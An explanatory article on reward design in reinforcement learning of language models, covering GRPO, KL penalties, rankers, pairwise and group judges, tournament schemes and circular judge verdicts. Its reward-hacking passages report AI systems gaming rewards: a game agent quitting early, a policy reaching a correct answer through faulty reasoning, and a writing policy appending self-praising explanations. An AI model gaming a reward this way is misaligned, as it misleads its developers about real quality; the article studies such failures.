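# Ranker-based and embedding-similarity rewards alongside specialist evaluators in reinforcement learning of language models

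## What are global and specialist evaluators in reinforcement learning of language models?

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a large language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on example exchanges so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an outside procedure called an evaluator gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. An evaluator can be a few lines of code or a second neural network.

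A specialist evaluator checks one property of a response, such as whether the result of a sum is right or whether the response follows a prescribed layout. A global evaluator gives the whole response one score. It may be a ranker, which is a model that orders several responses to the same prompt from better to worse, or a measure of embedding similarity. To measure embedding similarity, an encoder model turns each text into a vector (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is how close the response lies to a text chosen in advance.

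Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, called this pair "global evaluators" and combined them with a team of specialists in a single reward. The name is not standard. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simply uses the term "reward models" for models that learn from people's preferences to give a response a numerical score.

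### One training step

A step starts with a prompt, such as Lambert's example, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model being trained, called the policy, answers it several times. The answers differ because a language model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random according to a set of probabilities. Each complete answer is called a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm described here, reports 64 rollouts per question, but four are enough to follow the arithmetic.

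An evaluator then scores the rollouts. For a question like this one, it can be a verifier, a specialist evaluator that decides by rule or program whether an answer is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward in the usual way, as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A reference answer is a text that somebody wrote or selected beforehand, in this case "77". If two of the four rollouts end in 77, those two get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0.

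A raw reward is not yet much use. Whether a score of 0.7 deserves encouragement depends on what the policy normally gets on that prompt, so the algorithm needs a baseline, and the distance of a rollout's reward above or below the baseline is its advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, takes the baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* raises two objections to that network. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, which costs memory and computation, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with it and compares each rollout with the others from the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of G:

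Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. This example averages the squared deviations over the group size G, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) do in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Software that divides by G − 1 instead gets a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of about +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87.

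If all four rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, every difference from the mean is zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun define the result as zero. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, also get zero by giving the denominator a small positive floor. Either way, the reward on that prompt contributes nothing to the policy update. The same happens when all four answers are wrong.

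When only a few rollouts in a group succeed, each success gets a large advantage. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, and a single success among 64 rollouts would get +7.9. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and Lambert describes the effect as a bias towards questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division, but he notes that this puts less weight on hard questions where a rare success may be the most useful rollout in the batch.

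The same division also affects evaluators that give graded scores. Vojnovic and Yun point out that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the advantages. Only the order and relative spacing of the rewards matter. Four similarity scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 therefore produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A near-tie can lead to as large an update as a real difference in quality. In a group of two, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap.

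Last comes the update. GRPO gives every token of a rollout that rollout's advantage, so a lucky guess in the middle of a good answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the rollout. The "clip" part removes the incentive to go on once the probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 in a successful rollout gains nothing further after it reaches 0.12. The weights change, the policy writes new rollouts for new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

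### The penalty for leaving the starting point

Clipping limits each update separately, so a policy can still change a great deal over thousands of updates. Even a single update is not strictly bounded. Rane and colleagues note that a token's probability can keep changing after clipping removes that token's own gradient, because all tokens share the same weights. Lambert adds that many training runs take only one gradient step per batch. Clipping then has no effect, because the current weights are still identical to those that generated the rollouts.

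Most recipes therefore include a second restraint. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began, called the reference policy (a model, not to be confused with a reference answer, which is a text), and subtract from the objective a penalty for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

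Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the frozen copy, and the average is over responses sampled from the current policy. The penalty is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is large when the policy assigns high probability to text that is very unlikely under the frozen copy. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, token by token, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so it doesn't change the advantages.

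The penalty is used because the starting model is already good at many things that the reward does not measure. Lambert notes that a policy optimised too far can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

It is less clear how strongly the penalty constrains the policy in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun, who analyzed mathematically the policy that GRPO converges to, suggest that at this value the final policy may depend mostly on the reward and little on the reference policy. Their analysis covers simplified cases, such as questions with two possible answers. Some recipes omit the penalty, including that of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems using software tools and relies on a rule-based verifier. When the penalty is weak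 or absent, what the policy learns depends almost entirely on what the evaluator measures.

### A maths prompt and an essay prompt

For the sum of the primes, the specialist checks are easy to write. Developers prompt the policy to put its final answer in a box, a short text-matching rule extracts the answer, and the verifier compares it with 77. Developers can also add other specialists. The set Yang and colleagues describe for mathematics includes a check that the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags, a reward for laying out the argument in steps, and a penalty for repeated phrases.

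All of these checks can give full marks to a bad solution. For example, a rollout summing the primes below 20 could list them as 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. This list omits 2 and 7 and includes 9, which is not prime, but it still adds up to the correct answer, 77. The tags are in place, the steps are tidy and nothing repeats. A teacher would mark the solution down, but the verifier cannot because its rule discards everything outside the boxed answer.

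A prompt might ask for a short essay on opportunity cost, the value of the next best alternative that a choice makes you give up. Specialist checks can count the words, identify the language, detect repeated phrases or confirm that the essay contains an example. But no single text is correct, so scoring a response means weighing its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, a difficulty Lambert illustrates with nearly the same prompt. An essay that defined opportunity cost as the combined value of *all* the alternatives given up would get the central concept wrong and could still pass every specialist check.

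A specialist evaluator could check for that mistake, and it would not have to be a simple rule. Several of the specialist evaluators in Yang and colleagues' design are language models, each instructed to assess one dimension, and one such model could assess only the definition. Such checks help with mistakes that somebody foresaw, but they help less with an essay whose paragraphs are each acceptable and whose argument does not develop.

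A global evaluator judges the essay as a whole. A ranker would order the four rollouts from most to least helpful, while an embedding-similarity score would compare each with an essay that a person had written or approved. Both give some credit for qualities nobody listed. Neither explains its result, so a developer who sees a score of 0.8 cannot tell whether the definition was right. The top-ranked essay may also be wrong, since a ranker puts one essay first even when all four contain mistakes. Global evaluators can score the maths prompt as well. A ranker might well place the honest list of primes above the faulty one, but its ranking can be wrong, whereas the comparison with 77 is exact.

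### With a reference answer and without one

Whether an evaluator is global or specialist depends on how much of the response its score covers. Either kind may need a text to compare the response with, such as an answer key, or work without one.

| | Needs a reference answer | Needs none |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | Verifier that compares the boxed result with 77 | Format check, repetition penalty |
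| **Global** | Embedding similarity to a model essay | Ranker that orders four essays |

The columns overlap. Yang and colleagues allow similarity to be measured against the prompt instead of a reference answer, and a developer can show a ranker a reference essay along with the candidates. Unit tests for code are a mixed case among specialist evaluators. A unit test runs the program on known inputs and checks the outputs, so it requires known results but no reference solution, and very different programs can pass it.

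Neither distinction is the same as the one between rules and learned models. *DeepSeekMath* trained a neural reward model on labels from a rule about whether the answer was correct. The model gave graded scores, but it was trained to judge only correctness.

Keeping the two questions apart matters when comparing rewards. If a policy trained on embedding similarity outperforms one trained with a ranker, the similarity measure may be better at evaluating whole responses, or the first policy may have benefited from several thousand good reference essays that the ranker didn't have.

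### Reward hacking

Every evaluator is a proxy for something its designers want but cannot measure directly, and training pushes the model to exploit any gap between the two. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a game-playing program that loses points for playing badly and can learn to leave the game early. Leaving early is the better policy under the reward as written because it avoids the lost points, but it defeats the purpose of playing.

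Lambert calls the problem unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, but describes training on mathematics and code with exact checks as robust to it. The faulty list of primes suggests a limit to this robustness, because a policy that produces 77 by bad reasoning still fully satisfies the verifier, and the reward gives it no incentive to reason better.

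## What does a ranker measure, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A ranker measures predicted preference. Whereas a verifier checks a response against an answer key, a ranker is trained on comparisons in which a person, or increasingly a language model, marked which of two or more responses to the same prompt was better. The ranker learns to predict those marks, so it will reliably place the correct list of primes above the faulty one only if the people or models that made the choices tended to notice that sort of fault.

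### Four models that share the name

The standard ranker is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. Developers train it on labelled pairs of responses so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. In use, it scores each response separately, and sorting a group of responses by score gives a ranking.

A pairwise judge compares two responses and chooses between them. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one for Chinese creative writing from a 32-billion-parameter language model. Given two texts, it writes down the principles that matter for that piece of writing, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 if it gave the lower score to the text that annotators had preferred and +1 if it gave that text the higher score. The reward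 for a correct judgment was less than +1 if the scores were under 2 points apart. The order of presentation can sway such judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied the first example judgments, gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time, so the training data contained each pair in both orders.

A group ranker reads all the candidates at once. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one for machine translation, called the Group Relative Reward Model. It receives a source sentence and several translations, writes a comparison of them, then ranks them and scores each one. Its main training reward was the fraction of pairs it ordered correctly. Four translations make six pairs, so a ranking with one neighbouring pair swapped earns 5/6.

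Search engines use a different model with nearly the same name, the reranker, which estimates how relevant a document is to a query. Its training labels mark which passages address the query, not which of two relevant answers a reader would prefer. An essay that defines opportunity cost incorrectly is still highly relevant to a prompt about it. Using an off-the-shelf search reranker as a reward therefore mostly rewards the policy for staying on topic.

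### What a gap between two scores means

Most scalar reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances of winning. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, write it in the form that reward modelling uses, where r is the score of a response:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 more than B, A's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

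Training uses the same formula in reverse, to find scores that make the observed choices probable. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, it gives the actual choice a probability of 73%, and the push to widen the gap is proportional to the remaining 27%. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the push is proportional to 73%, so the pairs that the model gets wrong change its weights most.

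The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward model's scale has no meaningful zero, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Under Bradley–Terry, a large gap also means that people would agree on the winner, not necessarily that the winner is much better. If two essays are identical except for one misspelt word, nearly everybody would choose the clean copy, and 95% agreement corresponds to a gap of 2.9. If two essays approach the subject in entirely different ways and split their readers 60 to 40, the gap is only 0.4.

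### From wins to advantages

A pairwise judge gives no score that holds for a response on its own account, so its verdicts need converting. The simplest method is to let every response meet every other and count the wins. Suppose a policy has written four essays, A to D, and the judge has compared all six pairs:

| Essay | Beats | Wins | Win rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
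| B | C, D | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of opponents, here three. The average win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.37, so essay A gets (1 − 0.5)/0.37, or +1.34.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the reward from each response's rank, as 1 − rank/(n − 1), where the best response has rank 0. For the four essays this again gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but the two methods can differ if the verdicts are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A).

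### Why GRPO suits a ranker

GRPO already compares responses with one another, whatever the evaluator. Vojnovic and Yun rewrite the top half of its advantage formula as an average of differences:

rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) = (1/G) · Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

For essay A the differences are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.5. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards together leaves the advantages unchanged, so it doesn't matter that a Bradley–Terry scale has no fixed zero, and a developer can use raw wins, win rates or percentages and get the same update. PPO, by contrast, subtracts the drift penalty from the reward itself, so doubling all of a reward model's scores would halve the penalty's relative weight.

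With two rollouts per prompt, only the winner matters. Vojnovic and Yun show that in this case, apart from the penalty, the policy is maximising exactly its chance of beating a response drawn from its previous version.

The same normalisation can cause trouble when a language model scores responses one at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem they call discriminative collapse. As a policy improves, its responses grow alike and their scores crowd into a narrow band, say 0.8 to 0.9. When they had a judge score the same responses repeatedly, the scores for each response varied about as much as the scores of different responses. GRPO then enlarges these small, noisy differences to the same scale as large ones. Ranking avoids the crowding because ranks are always evenly spaced, but it doesn't remove the noise. If a judge must order four nearly equal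 essays, which one gets +1.34 and which gets −1.34 will depend partly on chance. Ranking helps to the extent that a judge can tell responses apart more reliably when it sees them together.

### Keeping the order and discarding the scores

Ranks need no pairwise judge. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, took an ordinary scalar reward model, sorted each group by its scores and threw the scores away. Their reasoning follows from how such models learn: training on comparisons teaches a model which response is better, and the distances between scores come out noisy and poorly calibrated. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the top response in a group of G an advantage of +2, the bottom one −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them:

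Aᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

where the best response has rank 1. The change can alter the direction of an update as well as its size. Suppose the reward model gives four responses 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.0. Under GRPO the advantages are +0.64, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid whatever the last response did and treats the other three as about equally good. Under GOPO they are +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, and the third response goes from encouraged to discouraged over a difference of 0.1. If that difference reflects a real preference, GOPO has picked up something that GRPO nearly ignored. If it is noise, GOPO has amplified it.

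Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version on two tasks, summarising posts and answering chat requests, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork. Each step used 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at equal stages of training. It judged them on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority of these five judgments decided the winner.

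The gains for this model were small. With responses sampled at a temperature of 0.5 (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), the GOPO policy's win rate ranged from 46% to 60% on summaries over ten checkpoints and from 47% to 60% on chat. The average was 53% on both tasks, and 50% would be a draw. GOPO reached the GRPO run's best validation reward early, at step 125 on summaries and step 175 on chat. At those points, GPT-5 rated it about level with the finished GRPO policy, with win rates of 50% and 52%. The 8-billion-parameter model did better on summaries, with win rates of 52% to 59% at the same temperature.

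Some of GOPO's speed may come from the size of its advantages rather than from ranking. Its evenly spaced values from +2 to −2 are larger than GRPO's advantages, which have a standard deviation of 1 whenever the rewards differ. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the mean squared advantage in a group of G responses is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 times GRPO's when G = 8. They also report that the GOPO policy drifted from its starting point faster. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would help separate the effect of the ordering from the effect of larger advantages. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difference in scale in *ArenaRL* by standardising their rank rewards as GRPO does.

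### The cost of comparing everything

Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses, 28 for eight, 120 for sixteen, and 2,016 for the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, doubles the number of judge calls. The judge's inputs can also be long. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to plan journeys using map searches and railway timetables, and their judge read two complete records of reasoning, tool use and final answer for each comparison.

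They therefore tried several schemes that needed less compute. In the simplest, the policy generates one response by always choosing its most probable token, and the judge compares every other response in the group with this fixed anchor. This ranks eight responses with seven comparisons, but two responses that both beat the anchor are never compared directly, so their order depends on scores from separate comparisons.

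A knockout tournament provides more informative comparisons. Eight responses need seven matches, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the last. The two best responses may meet in the first round, which would eliminate one of them too early. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the seven anchor comparisons to seed the draw, pairing the top seed with the bottom seed, so that strong responses would tend to meet late. Responses are ranked by the round they reach, and those eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores across their matches.

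Two further schemes came from sport. A double-elimination tournament drops a response only after its second defeat. A Swiss-system tournament pairs responses with equal records and eliminates none. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each scheme, using eight rollouts per prompt. Two language-model judges then compared its travel plans with those of a strong closed model:

| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate after training |
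|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Fixed anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as the full set of comparisons with half the compute. The 0.4-point gap between them amounts to roughly one of the 250 test queries. The anchor scheme used a quarter of the compute and still got more than two-thirds of the full set's improvement.

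With sixteen rollouts per prompt, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%. GRPO with the same judge model scoring each response separately finished at 16.4%, where the policy had started. Part of the 25-point gap may come from the judges' inputs, because the pairwise judge received the reasoning and tool calls while the pointwise judge received only the final answer. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two final judges, although Zhang and colleagues found that the language-model evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

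Jia and colleagues used a rougher shortcut for creative writing. Their algorithm picks one rollout at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the rest of the group with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and one that loses gets −1, with no further normalisation. If the second-best of four essays is the reference, the best gets +1 and the other two get −1, even though one is better than the other. If the best essay is the reference, all the others lose, and the algorithm drops prompts with results that lopsided.

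Jia and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, on far more data, and it predicted preferences better than the pairwise judge on a test set of creative writing (64.7% against 57.5%). But the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on their own 211 writing prompts (3.84 against 2.83), as rated by a separate reward model fitted to human preferences on those same prompts. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the scalar-trained policy scored higher (8.87 against 8.29), but Jia and colleagues discount that result because this policy had started to produce gibberish. It also appended long explanations of how well it had done, with an average measured length of 417 units, against 58 for the other policy.

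Both policies had started from a model without fine-tuning on examples. When they started from a fine-tuned model, the difference shrank (3.93 against 3.69), and in a human comparison on 166 prompts the pairwise-trained policy won 28, lost 18 and drew 120. The two systems differed in algorithm as well as in judge, so there are at least two possible explanations. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may poorly predict how a ranker behaves in training, or the random-reference method may have been the more stable algorithm.

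### Ranking the group in one pass

A group ranker reads every candidate once and writes one verdict, so it needs no schedule of matches. Yang, Cheng and colleagues built theirs by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, each with two to four translations ranked by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, they also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs taken from the Gemini annotations and a pointwise judge on separate scores from Gemini, both starting from the same model.

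On outside test sets, the group ranker put 64.4% of pairs in the right order on average, against 62.1% for the Bradley–Terry model, 48.6% for the pointwise judge and 40.0% for random guessing. The largest difference came on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the task was to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's. On that set, the group ranker scored 73.9%, the Bradley–Terry model 58.8% and the pointwise judge 38.4%. The pointwise judge could score below random guessing (44.7%) because a tie counts as an error when the correct answer has a winner, and pointwise judges often gave both translations full marks. Each group in this set held only two translations, so the result is stronger evidence for reading answers side by side than for reading them in large groups.

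Yang, Cheng and colleagues then used each evaluator as the GRPO reward for a translation policy, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried BLEURT, a learned measure that compares a translation with a human reference. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded the results out of 100:

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English, general | English to seven other languages | Chinese to English, hard | English to Chinese, hard |
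|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.50 | 65.71 | 80.76 | 74.30 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 82.00 | 83.35 | 81.85 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.86 | 64.93 | 85.60 | 66.91 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.01 | 8.15 | 84.25 | 46.42 |
| Group ranker | 89.85 | 83.86 | 87.30 | 84.36 |

The group ranker leads every column, but its largest margins arise because policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model or the pointwise judge tended to answer in English when the task called for another language, and neither evaluator penalised this. Where English was the right language, the group ranker led the Bradley–Terry model by 1.0 point on general text and 1.7 on hard text. BLEURT, which was given a reference translation, came within 2 points of the group ranker on the seven other languages.

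The method has acknowledged limits. A ranker trained on groups of up to four translations may lose accuracy on much larger groups. When all the translations are poor, the policy still gets a full positive advantage for the best of them. The ranker gives one verdict for the whole group, but it has to write its analysis token by token, while a scalar reward model needs only a single computation per response.

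### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

Song and colleagues point out another drawback of group rankers, which is that their scores can shift when the set of candidates changes. Their method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling, trains a judge on pairwise choices, as in a Bradley–Terry model. Like the pointwise judges above, this judge writes a critique and a score for one response at a time, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of responses.

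During training, the judge writes four scored critiques of the preferred response in each labelled pair and four of the rejected one, seeing only one response at a time. For example, the preferred response might score 8, 8, 7 and 5, averaging 7, and the rejected one 7, 6, 6 and 4, averaging 5.75. Each score for the preferred response earns +1 if it exceeds the rejected response's average and −1 otherwise, so the 5 is penalised. Each score for the rejected response earns +1 if it falls below the preferred response's average and −1 otherwise, so the 7 is penalised. For pairs where annotators had expressed a strong preference, the scores must clear the other response's average by a margin. GRPO then updates the judge using these rewards. Song and colleagues also tried a graded reward that kept increasing as the two responses' scores moved apart, but training collapsed as scores ran to the extremes.

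On two benchmarks for reward models, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 77.1%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same 21,000 pairs averaged 71.6% and a pairwise judge 77.7%, so scoring responses separately was nearly as accurate as comparing them in pairs when the judge wrote a critique first.

Song and colleagues next used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B on general questions without using the correct answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with either a pairwise judge called RRM or the scalar Skywork model. Averaging four of the judge's scores for each response raised accuracy to 56.6%, passing the result with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The larger Qwen2.5-14B rose from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% that earlier work had reached by training with the correct answers on four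 times as much data.

For eight rollouts, the new judge makes 8 evaluations per prompt, while RRM makes 32 because it draws four opponents for each response. Comparing every pair once would take only 28, so at this group size the saving doesn't depend on the quadratic growth that motivates the method. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. The new judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours afterwards. A plain Bradley–Terry model was faster than both because it outputs a score without generating text.

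## How do rankers fail when a model is trained against them?

A ranker can order every group of responses correctly and still train a policy badly, because the order does not show how good the responses are or how much they differ in quality. Rankers also make mistakes. Random ones mostly waste training, but the policy can exploit systematic ones, such as a preference for long answers.

### The best of a bad group

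Suppose all four essays on opportunity cost get the definition wrong. The best written essay still ranks first and gets an advantage of +1.34, the same as if all four had been right. A verifier that checked the definition would give each essay a reward of 0, so the group would have no effect on the policy.

This does little to reinforce the shared mistake. GRPO's advantages add up to zero across a group, so if all four essays contain the same wrong definition, the pushes towards it and away from it roughly cancel. The policy instead learns whatever set the best essay apart, perhaps a smoother introduction. Over many such prompts, its essays become better written but stay wrong, because the reward never corrects the definition. Ranking does have an advantage on prompts that the policy always fails, where a verifier provides no learning signal but a ranker can still reward the closest attempt.

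A strict ranking also exaggerates trivial differences, and the simplest remedy is to allow ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of language-model judges as a source of GRPO rewards, gives the example of eight responses with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, so that 15 of the 28 pairs are ties. GRPO gives the six equal responses an advantage of +0.47 each, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. Under a strict ranking with evenly spaced rewards, the same six responses would get advantages ranging from +1.53 to −0.65, although the judge had scored them equally. However, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward, so the study also counts these groups.

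Another remedy is to ignore score gaps smaller than a set margin, but this only helps if the size of a gap reflects a difference in quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this test. Converting scores to ranks would discard the gap sizes, even for a perfect model. In a group of red, green, blue and brown, one of the three correct colours would come third and get −0.45.

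A Bradley–Terry gap reflects agreement about the winner, so a margin could also keep a misspelling that everybody notices and discard a difference in approach that matters more but divides readers.

Neither ties nor margins set a minimum level of quality. In their work on translation, Yang and colleagues suggest adding a check on absolute quality to the ranking, but they leave this to future work. Under GRPO, subtracting the same amount from every reward in a poor group wouldn't work, because it leaves the advantages unchanged. The check could instead, for example, drop the group or measure each reward against a fixed standard rather than the group's average. Dropping the group loses the training signal from hard prompts. A fixed standard would discourage all four bad essays, but it would not give the policy an example of a good one.

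Language-model judges are also least reliable when they assess absolute quality. On Yang and colleagues' test of idioms, slang and technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the expert's translation in 88.9% of pairs when it saw both together, but in only 51.3% when it scored them separately, with ties again counted as errors. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.8% to 47.2%. Yang and colleagues still scored translations separately in their final evaluations, but they included a human reference translation in the judge's prompt, which they argue makes the scores more stable. Open-ended prompts often have no reference answer to include.

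### Circular verdicts

Pairwise judges can contradict themselves. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response has one win and one loss. All three win rates are 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the three comparisons produce no training signal. If a fourth response loses to all of them, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. The policy then learns to avoid the worst response, but not which of the other three is best.

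Researchers have measured how often this happens, though they count different things:

| Judge | Quantity counted | Rate | Rate for a coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Triples of responses that form a cycle | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples of responses that form a cycle | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | Groups of four containing a cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Groups of four containing a cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |
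| Qwen2.5-Max | Responses caught up in a cycle | 68.0% | – |

The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes no ties. Three responses make three pairs, which have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular. Four responses make six pairs, which have 64 possible outcomes, and only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking.

The figures for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). Each judge compared three models' answers to the same instructions, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. The closely matched case is more relevant to GRPO, where all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was about the same in both cases and close to that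 of random guessing. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the rates for groups of four. The much larger figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 68%, comes from *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared answers from at least seven models per question and counted every answer that belonged to a cycle. *ELSPR* also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict, and a cycle could include ties. The rate of contradiction in any three responses could therefore be much lower than 68%.

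A cycle can occur without any verdict being wrong, since A might be clearer than B, B more complete than C, and C more accurate than A. Liu and colleagues still treat most cycles as random error, and their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, depends on that assumption. It looks for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycles, then rewards each response with its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. Suppose the true order of five essays is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except one, preferring E to B. Counting wins would tie B with C at two each and D with E at one each. Every cycle runs through the verdict for E over B, so the method removes it. The rewards are then +4, +1, 0, −2 and −3, which put the essays in the right order.

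The method works here because the other verdicts show which one is wrong. But if the judge's only contradiction is a three-way cycle, removing any one of the three verdicts resolves it equally well, so both the choice and the resulting order are arbitrary. Plain win rates would at least have tied the three responses.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B, using 1,000 real user queries, Qwen3-32B as the judge, and five training runs per method. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting policy scored 49.1. Training on plain win rates raised this to 51.6, and removing cycles raised it to 52.9. Removing verdicts from cycles at random gave no improvement over plain win rates. The 1.3-point gain from removing cycles is small but probably real. It is about two standard errors, and removing cycles scored higher under each of four different judge prompts, by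 0.8 to 1.7 points.

One reason may be that random errors partly cancel out. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all their instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. A training run also averages over many prompts, so a circular verdict adds noise to one update without pulling the policy in a consistent direction.

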